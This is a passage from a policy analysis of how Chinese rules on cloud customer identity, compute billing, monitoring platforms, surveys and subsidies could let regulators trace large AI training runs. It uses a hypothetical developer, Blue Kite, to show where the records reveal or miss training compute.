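Suppose Blue Kite rents its 2,000 cards through five subsidiaries. Each takes 400 cards for 60 days and receives a bill for 576,000 card-hours. The group still uses 2.88 million card-hours, but no single customer appears to have used nearly enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3.

If all five subsidiaries rent from Alibaba Cloud, the provider holds five verified names and five credit codes, but its identity records don't necessarily show that the companies are related. Its sales staff may know, especially if the group negotiated its prices together. Egan and Heim point out that large orders for scarce chips usually involve advance requests and discussions with a sales team.

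If Blue Kite had instead opened all five accounts itself, Alibaba Cloud could add up their use by searching for a single credit code. Blue Kite could also have one account pay for the others and see all their spending, an arrangement that Alibaba Cloud's *Financial trusteeship overview* limits to accounts of the same legal entity. Real names therefore help a provider detect a company that splits its work among its own accounts, but help much less when the company splits it among subsidiaries.

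The task becomes harder if each subsidiary uses a different cloud provider. No provider then sees more than a fifth of the group's compute, and the identity laws don't require providers to compare their customers. A regulator could still link the subsidiaries by collecting all five providers' customer lists and looking up the credit codes in company registration records. If Blue Kite is the registered shareholder of all five subsidiaries, the link should be easy to find. The regulator could then add up the card-hours, but would still have to establish whether the five rentals were used for a single training run.

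China's existing rules help most with identifying customers. Verified company names and codes let a regulator start from legal entities that it can question or penalise, which is much better than starting from email addresses and payment cards. If a group doesn't try to hide its ownership, the regulator mostly needs to combine records to link its companies. A group that puts its subsidiaries in the names of friendly shareholders would be much harder to identify, because the regulator would need to know who actually controls each company, and cloud providers have no duty to find out.

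Even with a complete map of the group, subletting could hide who used the compute. Suppose one subsidiary passes its 400 cards to an unrelated developer. The account would still correctly name the subsidiary, and the company registry would still link it to Blue Kite. The regulator would count those 576,000 card-hours towards Blue Kite's total, while the developer that used them would not appear in the cloud provider's customer records.

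## What do providers record about each customer's use?

A verified name helps with metering only if the provider can link it to an amount of compute. Cloud companies count each customer's use because they charge for it, and two MIIT documents affect what they record. The 2026 billing notice is about accuracy. The January 2025 customer-data guidelines are about security, but under them, providers should also monitor customers' compute use.

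### The billing notice

MIIT sent the notice, document 459 of 2026, to its communications administrations, the three state-owned telecom operators, CAICT and the data centre companies themselves. Companies must bill accurately for these quantities:

- cloud servers: running time and public internet traffic;
- cloud storage: capacity and the number of read and write requests;
- AI compute: card-hours or core-hours;
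- calls to a large model: tokens;
- supercomputing: the time a customer occupies the machines, and the network and storage that go with them.

A core-hour is one processor core in use for one hour. A chip has many cores, so the same job amounts to far more core-hours than card-hours. The list doesn't include racks or electricity, the usual charges in colocation, so the notice adds little to what a regulator could learn about developers that keep their own chips in someone else's building.

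The mixture of units would make it harder to add up a customer's use across several providers. MIIT asks companies to "explore" a unified billing unit for the whole data centre business, but proposes no unit and sets no deadline. A common unit would help with metering only if it accounted for chip speed. A card-hour does not, because it counts an hour on an old card the same as an hour on a new one. MIIT also plans standards for assessing compute services, according to MLex's *China plans computing-service pricing, assessment standards as AI capacity surges*.

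Companies are to apply existing standards for testing billing systems to cloud servers and storage in every availability zone (a separately powered group of data centres). For compute services, they start with "typical regions", which MIIT doesn't define, and extend the tests to the rest later. Companies must count card-hours correctly everywhere, but for some time only part of the country's rented AI compute will have a meter that has passed a standard test. The office coordinating this work is responsible for telecom billing tests, which suggests the notice comes from the tradition of telecom regulation.

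Itemised bills must show the specification of the service, the detailed usage and how the charges add up. Companies must also warn customers about their charges and usage where necessary, which requires software that compares a running total with a threshold. The alerts at 50% and 80% that Egan and Heim proposed for very large users of compute would work in much the same way, but these warnings go to the customer, who might otherwise get an unexpectedly high bill.

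The communications administrations look for billing errors through monitoring platforms, technical spot checks or reports from companies. If a company evades this supervision or harms customers through inaccurate billing, they can summon it, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. In cases defined by law, they can add it to the list of dishonest telecom operators. Being on that list also counts against a company that applies for a data centre licence.

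The notice's requirements serve consumer protection. In its explanation of the notice, MIIT refers to customers' rights to know what they are buying, to choose and to trade fairly. An MIIT official told the news agency Xinhua that better billing supervision would also help fair competition. The notice doesn't limit how much computing a customer can use, so a correct bill for 10 million card-hours would comply. It also doesn't mention training, and companies don't have to record whether a card-hour went into training or inference.

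### The token pilots

In August 2026, a month before the date on the notice, MIIT began piloting token billing in Beijing, Zhejiang, Anhui and Guizhou. The pilots are meant to standardise what counts as a billable token, check reported usage, look for billing risks and gather experience for wider use.

Tokens have become a mass-market product in China, which used 140 trillion a day in March 2026, up from 100 billion a day in early 2024 (CGTN, 2026). Telecom operators sell them in monthly plans, like mobile data. People's Daily (2026) listed a China Telecom plan with 10 million tokens for 9.9 yuan, while a China Mobile plan in Hubei offered 18,000 calls to a model, of any length, for 7.9 yuan. Because the plans use different units, a customer can't easily tell which is the better deal.

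Customers can't easily check the count either. MIIT names long conversations and AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, as likely sources of dispute. In a conversation, the model may have to process everything said so far before each new answer. If each exchange adds 500 tokens and the provider charges for the whole conversation every time, it bills the customer for 27,500 tokens over ten exchanges, although the text contains only 5,000.

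The pilots concern finished models, so they won't reveal a training run. Reliable token counts could still help a regulator examine a provider's total compute, by making it easier to exclude chips that are producing billed tokens and therefore not training anything.

### Monitoring under the customer-data guidelines

MIIT issued the customer-data guidelines on 13 January 2025 as an annex to a circular on data centres. They divide the data centre business into hosting, storage and computing, and explicitly list model training and compute scheduling among the computing services. By contrast, a regulator has to infer that the licensing catalogue covers rented AI compute.

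Under MIIT's guidelines, providers of storage and computing should monitor their resources in real time, analyse how customers use them and give early warning of abnormal use. MIIT repeats this for compute services in particular and adds that providers should respond promptly to abnormal use, for example by changing how they allocate compute or by suspending the resources.

A company that sells or leases servers or network equipment should also keep a ledger of each item's brand, model, key performance figures, purchase date, source and security status. If every company that leases AI servers kept its ledger properly, the ledgers together would come close to a register of rented chips, detailed enough to estimate how fast each cluster could run. The ledger does not have to name the customer using each machine, so a regulator would have to match it with the provider's contracts or bills to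 learn who was using what.

The division into three kinds of business leaves some doubt about whether providers must monitor the rentals that matter most, those of whole GPU servers. MIIT puts equipment leasing under hosting, where the duties concern the ledger, the building and who enters it, but puts real-time monitoring of use under storage and computing. A provider that rents out whole servers could argue that it only leases equipment and need not monitor how customers use it. The argument would be weak for a cloud company that sets up and runs a training cluster for its customer, since that looks like a compute service. It would be stronger for Hongjing, whose leased servers sit in Company X's data centre. Hongjing may even fall outside the guidelines, because they address data centre operators and its lease may not make it one.

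### Are the guidelines binding?

The circular's name suggests advice, and Global Times' *China to strengthen internet data center security, ensuring economic and national stability* (2025) described it as "specific guidance". Lawyers described it as imposing requirements. MIIT "requires" operators to improve their protection of customer data, according to Dacheng's law-firm newsletter, *China Monthly Data Protection Update* (2025). Gong, Luo and Dong (2025) also wrote of requirements in *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection*.

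The wording of the circular supports the lawyers. Under Article 12, companies that offer compute services "shall" be able to monitor unusual use of compute, give early warning of it and respond to emergencies, according to the summary in China Law & Practice's *Circular on Strengthening the Protection of the Security of Customer Data* (2025). Under Article 14, they "may" assess their own data protection or hire someone to do it. MIIT evidently distinguished duties from suggestions and made monitoring a duty. The guidelines also distinguish the two, since they only "encourage" companies to use domestic security equipment when serving government customers.

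The guidelines contain no penalties, however. Any fine would have to come from the laws behind them, which include the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the State Council's *Network Data Security Management Regulations*. Dacheng reports an example from Ningbo, where a technology company failed to protect a chemical plant's surveillance video and people abroad repeatedly got into the cameras through weak passwords. The local cyberspace administration fined the company 50,000 yuan under the Data Security Law, and the manager responsible 10,000 yuan.

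That company had let data leak. It would be harder to fine a cloud provider under the same law just for failing to notice that a customer was training a large model, because no data would have been lost or stolen. A licensed company would probably be unwise to ignore the guidelines, but real penalties are likely only where doing so also breaks a data-security law.

### What counts as "abnormal"?

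MIIT does not define abnormal use. It gives no number of cards, length of job or pattern of activity that should set off a warning, so each provider has to choose its own criteria.

Abnormal use in the guidelines seems to mean security and reliability problems, since they discuss it alongside balancing the load between machines and keeping resources available. LexisNexis' *MIIT to Enhance Customer Data Security Protection of Internet Data Center* (2025) summarises related duties to detect unusual data traffic and unauthorised exports of data. For example, a small company's account might suddenly start 300 GPU servers at three in the morning because someone has stolen the password.

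On this reading, even the largest training runs would count as normal use. Suppose Blue Kite runs its 2,000 rented cards at full load for two months. It ordered the cluster for heavy use, it pays its bills, and model training is one of the services on MIIT's list, so the monitoring system would be more likely to raise an alarm if the cards sat idle.

The missing definition leaves MIIT some discretion. MIIT planned further data-security standards and wanted outside bodies to assess providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted measures to strengthen customer data*. A later standard could classify certain large jobs as abnormal unless the customer had declared them in advance. Providers would already have much of what they need to detect and suspend such jobs. But MIIT has published nothing to suggest it plans this, and a standard written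 to protect customers' data would be an odd place to limit AI training.

### What a provider should not open

The guidelines also restrict how a provider can investigate its customers. Without the customer's authorisation, it must not collect, store, use, process, transmit, provide, disclose or destroy customer data in any form, unless another law or regulation provides otherwise. An authorised engineer should get only the access needed for the task, and the provider should log the request, the approval and the engineer's actions.

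To work out what Blue Kite is doing, a cloud provider has to rely on what it can observe from outside, such as how many cards Blue Kite holds and for how long, how much power the servers draw, how much data passes between them, and how much storage they fill. The provider could answer the question in minutes from the training code, the text or the half-finished model, but it cannot simply read or copy those files.

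MIIT doesn't say whether these usage records are themselves customer data. Providers can almost certainly use them for their own purposes, because they could not monitor compute in real time or bill accurately without them. It is less clear whether a provider may pass a named customer's records to someone else. Before providing customer data to an outsider, a company must tell the customer the purpose, method, scope and safeguards, and get the customer's authorisation. If usage records count as customer data, a provider could not, without that authorisation, volunteer them to a regulator or to a rival cloud company that wanted to compare customers.

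The exception for other laws and regulations could remove that obstacle. Read literally, though, it requires a law or regulation, so another MIIT notice would not be enough.

### Three products compared

How much a provider can observe depends heavily on what it sells. A customer that rents dedicated servers controls the operating system and everything that runs on it. The provider can measure electricity and network traffic from outside, but it may need the customer to install monitoring software to see how busy each chip is. The provider knows how many cards Blue Kite holds but may not know how Blue Kite divides them.

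On a managed training platform, the customer hands part of that work to the provider. The customer submits a job that specifies the number of cards, the software to load and the location of the data. The platform finds free cards, starts the job, may restart it after a fault, and keeps a record of it. The provider would have ten entries if Blue Kite ran ten projects on 200 cards each, but only one if it used all 2,000 cards for a single run.

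With model calls, the provider has to process the customer's text to answer, so it handles more of the customer's content than under the other two arrangements.

| | Whole dedicated servers | Managed training platform | Model calls by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer controls | The whole software system | The code and data in each job | The requests it sends |
| Usual basis of the bill | Cards or servers held, busy or idle | Cards assigned to jobs, or reserved in advance | Tokens in and out |
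| Can the provider count the cards in one job? | Only by inference | Yes | Yes, since it assigns them |
| Can it tell training from inference? | Often, from power and traffic | Usually, from the service chosen | Yes, it is inference |
| What it should leave closed | Disks, memory, code and model | Code, training data and saved models | Requests and answers, beyond what the service needs |

The managed platform gives a regulator the best records of training, but a developer that wants privacy can avoid it. Large developers can do this more easily because their engineers can schedule jobs and repair failures themselves. If Beijing used job records to supervise AI training, some customers would probably move to dedicated servers. The provider would still bill them for card-hours but would no longer have a list of their jobs.

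### Blue Kite's bill

Suppose Blue Kite rents its 2,000 cards as dedicated servers from 1 September to 30 October. The bill below contains the elements MIIT requires, with invented prices.

| Line | Entry | What a regulator would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Blue Kite and its credit code | Which legal entity rented the cards, but not who owns it or whether it sublet them |
| Period | 60 days | The rental lasted long enough for a large training run; DeepSeek-V3 took about 57 days |
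| Specification | 250 servers with eight cards each, card model named, one region | How many cards there were, how fast they could run and roughly where they were |
| Compute | 2,880,000 card-hours at 10 yuan: 28,800,000 yuan | The most compute Blue Kite could have used |
| Storage | 2,000 terabytes for two months: 600,000 yuan | There was room for training text and many saved copies of a model, or for a video library |
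| Outbound internet traffic | 1 terabyte: 800 yuan | Very little, for the reasons below |
| Total | 29,400,800 yuan | How much the customer spent |

The billing notice should make the compute line more reliable, but that line still records what Blue Kite reserved, which may be more than it used. If half the cards stood idle for two weeks, 336,000 of the billed card-hours would have gone unused.

The traffic line on a bill may not distinguish a training run from a chatbot, even though a chatbot constantly sends answers to the public, because text takes up very little space. One terabyte could be a single copy of a finished model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, or 500 million chatbot answers of about 650 Chinese characters. The model would leave in one large transfer, while the answers would go out day and night, but a bill that gives one figure for two months doesn't show the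 timing.

Subsidies give some customers a reason to supply more detail. Shanghai subsidizes the rental of AI compute for developing or applying large models. The city's economy and informatization commission excludes storage, network and security services from the subsidy and pays for token-based model calls under a separate scheme. A company that wants the compute subsidy needs to separate those costs from its compute costs, and by applying it tells the city broadly what it used the chips for. The subsidy covers only rentals from unaffiliated providers, so the city learns nothing from it about a technology group that uses its own cloud.

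The most useful evidence about Blue Kite would probably be internal network traffic and power readings, which could show whether all 2,000 cards were working on a single training run. Both would probably be missing from the bill. Providers commonly include the fast network between servers in the price of a cluster, so they don't need to itemise its traffic. They also pay for the electricity themselves and recover the cost through the price of a card-hour.

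A regulator would have to ask for these operating records separately, and by then the provider might have deleted them. Neither MIIT's billing notice nor its guidelines set a minimum period for keeping them. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, but it is doubtful whether readings of power and chip activity count as network logs. A provider could keep Blue Kite's invoices for years and delete the readings soon after the rental ended.

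## Which of these records reach the state?

A cloud provider's bills and usage records stay with the provider unless it hands them over to comply with a rule, claim a subsidy or answer an official request. Several Chinese agencies collect data about computing, and in September 2026 officials announced unified monitoring of compute nationwide. Most of the data they have described is about facilities.

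Suppose Blue Kite's provider has 10,000 cards in one building and reports every day that 8,000 of them are in use. An agency that receives the report learns how much compute the building holds and how busy it is, but not that Blue Kite has 2,000 of the cards. The 8,000 could be rented by four customers of Blue Kite's size or by 8,000 students with one card each. Only the four large customers could be training something like DeepSeek-V3, so the agency needs usage by customer to meter training.

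### The information security management system

Every licensed data centre company must run an information security management system, one of four systems tested before the company gets its licence. The company installs the software in its own network, and the communications administration runs a corresponding system that receives the company's reports and sends back instructions.

MIIT designed the system to police websites. The company uploads basic records about its machine rooms, its customers, and the IP addresses and domain names they use, and updates these when they change. It also keeps logs of visits to the sites it hosts, which the communications administration can search. If officials send it a list of banned sites or words, the company has to find the material, block it and report back.

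The state therefore gets customers' identities through the system, but probably not their compute use. MIIT's 2017 standard for testing the system and its interfaces replaced one from 2012 and draws on another from 2015, so the design is older than today's market for rented AI chips. The 2017 standard also applies to internet access companies, which have no card-hours to report.

IP addresses are a poor measure of card-hours. Blue Kite's 2,000 cards exchange data over a private network inside the building and can share a few public addresses, so a large cluster may look smaller in these records than a company that hosts websites. The visitor logs don't help either, because a training run has no visitors.

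MIIT could add compute to the system by revising the standard and retesting companies' software. It would not need to build a new connection to each licence holder, and the customer's name would already be in the records. There is no sign that MIIT has decided to do this.

### The China Computing Power Platform

MIIT's main source of live data on compute is the China Computing Power Platform. One part collects monitoring data on facilities, and another is an online marketplace where providers list compute for sale. Ten provincial-level platforms had joined by August 2025. People's Posts and Telecommunications News, an industry newspaper, reported that all 31 had joined by September 2026, when the organisers of an industry conference in Langfang announced that the platform had achieved unified national monitoring.

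The number 31 refers to provinces, not data centres. A province can connect its platform while some of its data centres send no data, and the newspaper does not report what share of facilities or chips is covered. MIIT's deadline for automated monitoring in the provinces and at the major compute companies was the end of 2026, so some of those companies may not have been connected by the time of the September announcement.

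CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, told Xinhua that the system makes it possible to count the country's compute, track its condition and monitor its operation. The industry newspaper lists policymaking, industry regulation and innovation among the data's uses. It describes scattered facilities, poor inventories and weak coordination between regions, which leave chips idle in one place and scarce in another. An agency can work on all of these problems with totals for each facility, and none of the September announcements mentions data on individual customers.

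The best-known result of this counting is the national total. In a CCTV report carried by National Business Daily, MIIT's chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, put China's AI compute at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year. Economic Information Daily specifies that this is the chips' combined rated speed for calculations with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI. The figure doesn't show how much of that speed anyone used.

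A single training run is too small to notice in a total this large. One H800 is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second in this format, so the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 come to about 2 EFLOPS, less than a thousandth of the national stock. The official total at the end of March was 1,882 EFLOPS, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). China therefore added more than 3 EFLOPS a day that spring, which is more than one such cluster. An official would have to look at individual buildings to notice the cluster, and even then would see only that a large number of cards were busy.

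The platform has also accumulated billions of monitoring records, but that number is weak evidence that its monitoring is detailed or broad. Ten thousand servers each sending one reading a minute would produce over five billion records a year. If each held eight H800s, those servers would make up less than 4% of the national total.

The marketplace is more likely to have customers' names. It has more than 10,000 registered corporate users, over 200 providers and more than 2,000 products. When a company orders compute there, the operator presumably learns who placed the order and how the compute was listed. But a developer that wants thousands of cards can negotiate directly with a large cloud company, and the marketplace would then have no record of the order.

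### What the 60 percent figure measures

In the same month, People's Daily reported in a headline that more than 60 percent of China's compute was under monitoring. The figure is for a trial platform of the national integrated computing network, not for MIIT's platform. The network is a project of the National Development and Reform Commission and the National Data Administration to link computing centres across the country. Its trial platform is for monitoring compute and for dispatch (sending computing jobs to wherever there is suitable capacity).

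People's Daily doesn't define the total behind its percentage. According to an announcement two weeks earlier, reported in Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), the National Data Administration was monitoring 1.45 million PFLOPS (1,450 EFLOPS) of AI compute, again measured with 16-bit numbers. That is 66% of the 2,185 EFLOPS that China had in June, so the headline probably means that the platform covers about two-thirds of the country's AI compute by rated speed.

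The monitored share could fall quickly. By the end of September the national total had grown to 2,592 EFLOPS, according to an MIIT figure reported by Yicai, and the same 1,450 EFLOPS would be only 56% of that. To keep its coverage steady, the agency has to connect new facilities as fast as companies build them. A regulator interested in training could ignore the unmonitored third if it consisted of small, half-empty data centres, but it might include clusters that large developers keep for themselves. Neither article lists the facilities that have joined.

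Neither article mentions tenant data or specifies what each facility reports. Gao Wen, the laboratory director who described a live database covering 70% of the country's compute, presented it as the first of three stages. In the second, over the next five years, the network would start coordinating jobs among selected participants, at first within companies or between partners. Moving jobs freely between providers could take another decade or two.

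Dispatch could eventually bring in customer data, because a dispatcher has to know what a customer wants before it can find suitable GPU cards. More than 20 dispatch organisations have joined the trial platform. According to TMTPost, one of them, the National Supercomputing Internet, brings together over 250,000 GPU cards, and its work for the trial includes connecting its operations to the monitoring system. It may hold detailed records of its users, but it is not public whether it passes on their names or only the number of cards in use.

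The dispatch system is also far from settled. Zhang Huawei, a product manager for China Mobile's dispatch platform, told People's Daily that the industry still had to work out how to dispatch compute, whether to have a single dispatcher and how to share the proceeds. A cloud company might reasonably hesitate to give its customer list to a platform it shares with competitors.

### Counting chips by survey

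The state has also asked companies directly what their data centres contain. For its 2024 survey, MIIT had companies use the China Computing Power Platform's registration system to report every centre with more than 100 standard racks. Companies in Shanghai had until 13 January 2025 to do so, according to the city economy and informatization commission's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025).

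The survey counts every 2.5 kilowatts of power as one standard rack, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. A server with eight H800s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 25 such servers, or 200 cards, would reach it. DeepSeek-V3's cluster would have counted as about 1,000 standard racks. A complete register would therefore include every building large enough for a training run of that size, along with many ordinary data centres.

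A second survey, in April 2025, included more questions about the chips. The National Development and Reform Commission, MIIT and the National Data Administration ordered it nationwide, and Shanghai's notice went to telecom operators, cloud companies and owners of computing facilities. Recipients had to report on facilities they had built, were building or planned to build. The form covered investment, operations, racks, computing capacity, the number of chips and the share made in China. Companies submitted two stamped paper copies and one on a USB stick.

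The listed items include nothing about customers, but the survey is still useful for metering because it covers facilities rather than sales. Shanghai applied it to computing facilities built in the city and did not exempt those that serve only their owner. A developer that trains on its own chips needs no data centre licence and bills nobody for the compute, but its cluster could appear in the survey.

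The April survey's main weakness is its age, since it recorded the situation at midnight on 31 March 2025. The 177% growth rate implies that China had about 790 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of June 2025, so operators added nearly two-thirds of the June 2026 total after the survey. The list of planned facilities would have included some of those additions. A regulator that relied on the survey to find large clusters would still need to repeat it often, or replace it with automatic reports, as MIIT is now trying to do.

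### Labels for compute

MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), an action plan for connecting computing resources, would give each pool of "public" compute a standard identifier showing its owner, industry, location, type and specifications. The plan doesn't define "public", but it has providers use the identifiers when they register, measure and trade compute, which suggests the term means capacity offered to outside customers. A developer's private cluster would probably not get an identifier.

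MIIT wanted to have the standards and identifiers in place by the end of 2026, build national, regional and industry platforms, and connect the public compute of the country's leading providers. By 2028, it wants to have connected public compute nationwide in a standard way. CAICT launched an earlier platform in July 2024. According to a financial news commentary on the launch, users could look up how much of each provider's capacity was occupied and how many GPU cards it had. The information was organised by provider, so users could see that a cluster was full but not which customers were using it.

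An identifier works like a number plate on a rental car. It helps the authorities recognise the car and find the rental company, but they need the company's records to learn who was driving. Metering depends more on what information will accompany the code than on the code itself.

MIIT's *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, the construction plan for the network's nodes, comes closer to customer data. Under the plan, communications administrations build the identifier system and a monitoring system in each region as part of their regulatory role. The monitoring system collects "business information" in real time from the computing resources, the platforms that offer them, the dispatch services and the applications. The regional node then reports to a national node.

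The plan doesn't specify what "business information" includes, so it could mean anything from the number of cards sold to a list of named buyers. Users who want compute submit their requirements to the node's service centre, so the node will hold some customer information for the deals it arranges. Companies that resell or dispatch compute must also register there to qualify for that work. Registration could help with firms such as Hongjing, which sublets servers, because a regulator would at least know which companies stand between the owner and the user.

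The node network is the most promising route to a national meter, because the communications administrations run the monitoring and the reports already go to a central point. But the network is incomplete. Seventeen regional nodes had been approved by September 2026, and an approved node is not necessarily running. MIIT also hasn't presented the network as a way to restrain AI. The action plan promotes systems that could spread a job over 10,000 cards, and clusters of mixed chips large enough to train models with trillions of parameters.

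### Access on demand

Officials can also ask for records that they don't receive automatically. Communications administrations inspect the companies they license, and now have to check billing accuracy too. An inspector who compares an itemised bill with the provider's usage data sees how many card-hours a named customer used. But inspectors work from samples and look for billing errors, so a very large but correct bill would give them no reason to act.

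The police have broader powers of inspection. Under 2018 Ministry of Public Security rules, officers can enter a data centre company's offices and machine rooms, ask managers for explanations, and read and copy material relevant to the inspection. They check, among other things, whether the company has recorded who hosts or rents machines there. Because the rules concern network security, these inspections cover the customer list more directly than the usage data.

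Two national laws also require companies to help police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give these agencies technical support. Article 35 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, lets the agencies obtain data after a strict approval procedure and obliges companies to cooperate. A company that refuses can be fined between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan.

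MIIT's customer-data guidelines make an exception for other laws, which also covers Article 35. In a criminal or national security case, a provider might therefore have to hand over Blue Kite's usage records, and perhaps its training code, without Blue Kite's consent.

Article 35 limits the purposes for which data can be requested. Training a large model is legal, and the article gives powers to the police and state security agencies, so an MIIT official could not use it to get a monthly list of the biggest customers. Those agencies could probably justify questions about a particular developer, because Chinese law defines national security broadly. A permanent feed of every customer's card-hours would be harder to justify as part of an investigation.

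On-demand access works best when officials already have a suspect. If they suspected Blue Kite, they could ask its provider for two months of records and get far more detail than any monitoring platform offers. Without a suspect, they could ask the largest cloud companies which customers had held more than 1,000 cards in the past month. The list would be short and easy for the providers to produce, but it would be out of date as soon as a customer moved, and it would miss a group that had divided its order among subsidiaries.

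### Where names and usage meet

The channels differ most in whether they connect a customer to an amount of compute.

| Channel | Who receives the data | How often | Level of detail | Customer and usage together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security management system | Communications administrations | When records change; logs on request | Customers, IP addresses, website logs and banned content | Customer, but probably no compute use |
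| China Computing Power Platform | MIIT, with provincial platforms | Real time | Compute resources and their operation | None announced |
| Trial dispatch platform | National Data Administration | Ongoing; exact interval unpublished | AI compute capacity | None announced |
| Surveys | Local departments and national agencies | At set dates | Racks, chips and domestic share by facility | No |
| Interconnection nodes | Communications administrations and the national node | Real time | Identifiers and "business information" | Possibly |
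| Access on demand | The agency that asks | Case by case | Potentially everything the provider has kept | Yes |
| Xiamen's city platform | Xiamen | Daily, with hourly readings | Named customers, cards, use and contracts | Yes |

The last row comes from *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), a technical specification for the dispatch platform of Xiamen, a port city in Fujian province. It lists the data that computing centres send to the platform and is much more specific than the national announcements. Each centre reports the name, unified social credit code and industry of every company that rents its compute. It also reports daily how much compute each customer rented, split between Chinese and Nvidia chips.

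The centre also sends 24 hourly readings of how heavily each customer used its GPUs, GPU memory, CPUs, storage and network connection. A separate list gives the brand, model and rated speed of every card. For each contract, the centre reports the price and the start and end dates, and can attach the files.

If Blue Kite rented its 2,000 cards in a Xiamen centre that followed the specification, the city would receive Blue Kite's name and credit code on each of the 60 days. If the cards were H800s, the daily entry would show about 2,000 PFLOPS of Nvidia compute. The city would also receive 1,440 hourly readings of how heavily Blue Kite used the chips. It could then identify the customer, estimate its card-hours and notice idle cards.

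The specification also defines a whole centre's GPU "usage rate" as the share of capacity rented out, which can make the facility total misleading. A centre that has rented out half its compute reports 50% even if every chip is idle. Only the hourly readings for each customer show whether anyone is using the chips.

Even this platform isn't designed to identify AI training. The contract form has a code for the customer's field of application, with 13 choices that include smart manufacturing, smart healthcare and smart agriculture, but not model training. A developer of a general language model would have to choose the closest field, although the form also has space for a description.

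Subsidies may explain why Xiamen wants so much detail, though the specification doesn't give this reason. The city sets aside up to 50 million yuan a year to help companies develop, train and apply large models. Under its 2024 notice, it offers to cover up to half the cost of rented AI compute for companies that spend at least 50,000 yuan a year. Daily figures for each customer would help officials check subsidy claims.

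Neighbouring Jiangxi also links names to rentals through subsidies. Under its voucher rules, the province issues vouchers for renting AI compute and pays them out through a provincial dispatch platform according to actual spending. The scheme covers only customers that apply. A company that wanted to keep a large training run secret could pay the full price, and a cap on each company's claims, such as Xiamen's, makes the subsidy less attractive to the biggest users.

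Xiamen's specification sets out how to send the data, but not whether centres must send it or how many have done so. Its sample entries name Baidu but use invented customers, so they are not enough to show that Baidu has connected. The legal basis is also uncertain, because a city's technical document is neither a law nor a regulation. A centre might therefore need its customers' authorisation before sending their usage figures.

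The data also goes to a city platform. Fujian is among the 31 provinces connected to the China Computing Power Platform, so there may be a technical route to Beijing, but nothing published shows that customers' names or hourly readings are sent that way. The city platform covers only the centres that report to it. If Blue Kite rented 400 cards in Xiamen and 1,600 in Inner Mongolia, Xiamen would have an accurate record of only a fifth of Blue Kite's compute.

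## How much AI training runs on a few licensed clouds?

Beijing would have to collect customers' names and usage from cloud providers to get records like Xiamen's for the whole country. That would be manageable if a few companies rented out most of the compute. A handful of firms dominate China's cloud market, but most published market shares measure revenue from all kinds of computing, not just AI. Some of the largest developers also train on chips they own, which bring in no rental revenue.

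### The largest providers

Alibaba Cloud comes first on most measures. In the fourth quarter of 2025 it had 37% of mainland China's $14.7 billion cloud infrastructure market, ahead of Huawei Cloud with 17% and Tencent Cloud with about 10%, according to *Mainland China Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rises 26% in Q4 2025* (2026), a release from the market research firm Omdia. In the third quarter the shares were 36%, 16% and 9%, according to Omdia's *Mainland China’s cloud infrastructure market accelerates to 24% growth in Q3 2025* (2026). The three companies' combined share rose from 61% to about 64%.

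Omdia counts servers, development platforms and similar services that an outside provider hosts and customers use over the internet. That is close to what the cloud sub-category covers, and it leaves out computers that companies run for themselves. Another research firm, Gartner, puts Alibaba Cloud's share of China's infrastructure market at 32.8% for all of 2025, up from 30.1% in 2024, according to China Innovation Watch's *Alibaba Cloud’s China IaaS share hits 32.8% on AI demand* (2026).

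CAICT's list of market leaders for 2025 includes Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and two state-owned carriers, China Telecom and China Mobile. CAICT estimates market shares from company accounts, interviews, its own cloud assessments and past data. It also uses the licensing system to define the market. For example, it excludes content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, because they need a separate licence.

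A regulator that collected records only from the AI giants Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would miss Huawei, the second-largest cloud company, and both carriers. General cloud rankings can also mislead, because Baidu and ByteDance are more prominent in AI services than in renting out servers. CAICT lists Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, Tencent and China Telecom as the leaders in development platforms.

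The order changes again for calls to finished models. Volcano Engine handled nearly half of them in 2025, followed by Alibaba Cloud, Baidu AI Cloud, SiliconFlow and China Mobile's cloud, according to the research firm IDC's figures in CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026). Cheng's *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market* reports that business customers used 1,944 trillion tokens that year, 16 times as many as in 2024, and that Volcano Engine's share grew even as more competitors entered.

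ByteDance's own count, which may include more than business customers, is much larger. It passed 100 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, when the whole country used about 140 trillion a day, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, ByteDance processed around 70% of China's tokens. Token counts measure inference, so this figure is weak evidence of ByteDance's share of training.

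Omdia's estimate of the AI infrastructure market best matches rented training compute. It covers the GPUs, storage and networks that customers rent for AI work. Alibaba Cloud (2026) announced that it had 38.6% of this market in 2025. Alibaba had an obvious interest in publicising the result, but the figure is in line with its share of the wider cloud market.

| What the ranking measures | Period | Leaders | Weakness as a guide to training |
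|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure spending (Omdia) | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Alibaba 37%, Huawei 17%, Tencent about 10% | Includes all ordinary cloud computing |
| Public cloud infrastructure (CAICT) | 2025 | Alibaba, China Telecom, China Mobile, Huawei, Tencent | Includes all ordinary cloud computing |
| Public cloud platforms (CAICT) | 2025 | Alibaba, Baidu, Volcano Engine, Tencent, China Telecom | Includes databases and other software tools |
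| AI infrastructure rental (Omdia, through Alibaba Cloud) | 2025 | Alibaba 38.6% | Combines training with inference |
| Calls to finished models (IDC, through CnTechPost) | 2025 | Volcano Engine nearly half, then Alibaba and Baidu | Covers inference only |

Together, the rankings point to seven large companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, China Mobile, China Telecom, Huawei and Tencent. It is harder to establish whether their customer lists would cover most of the AI training done in China.

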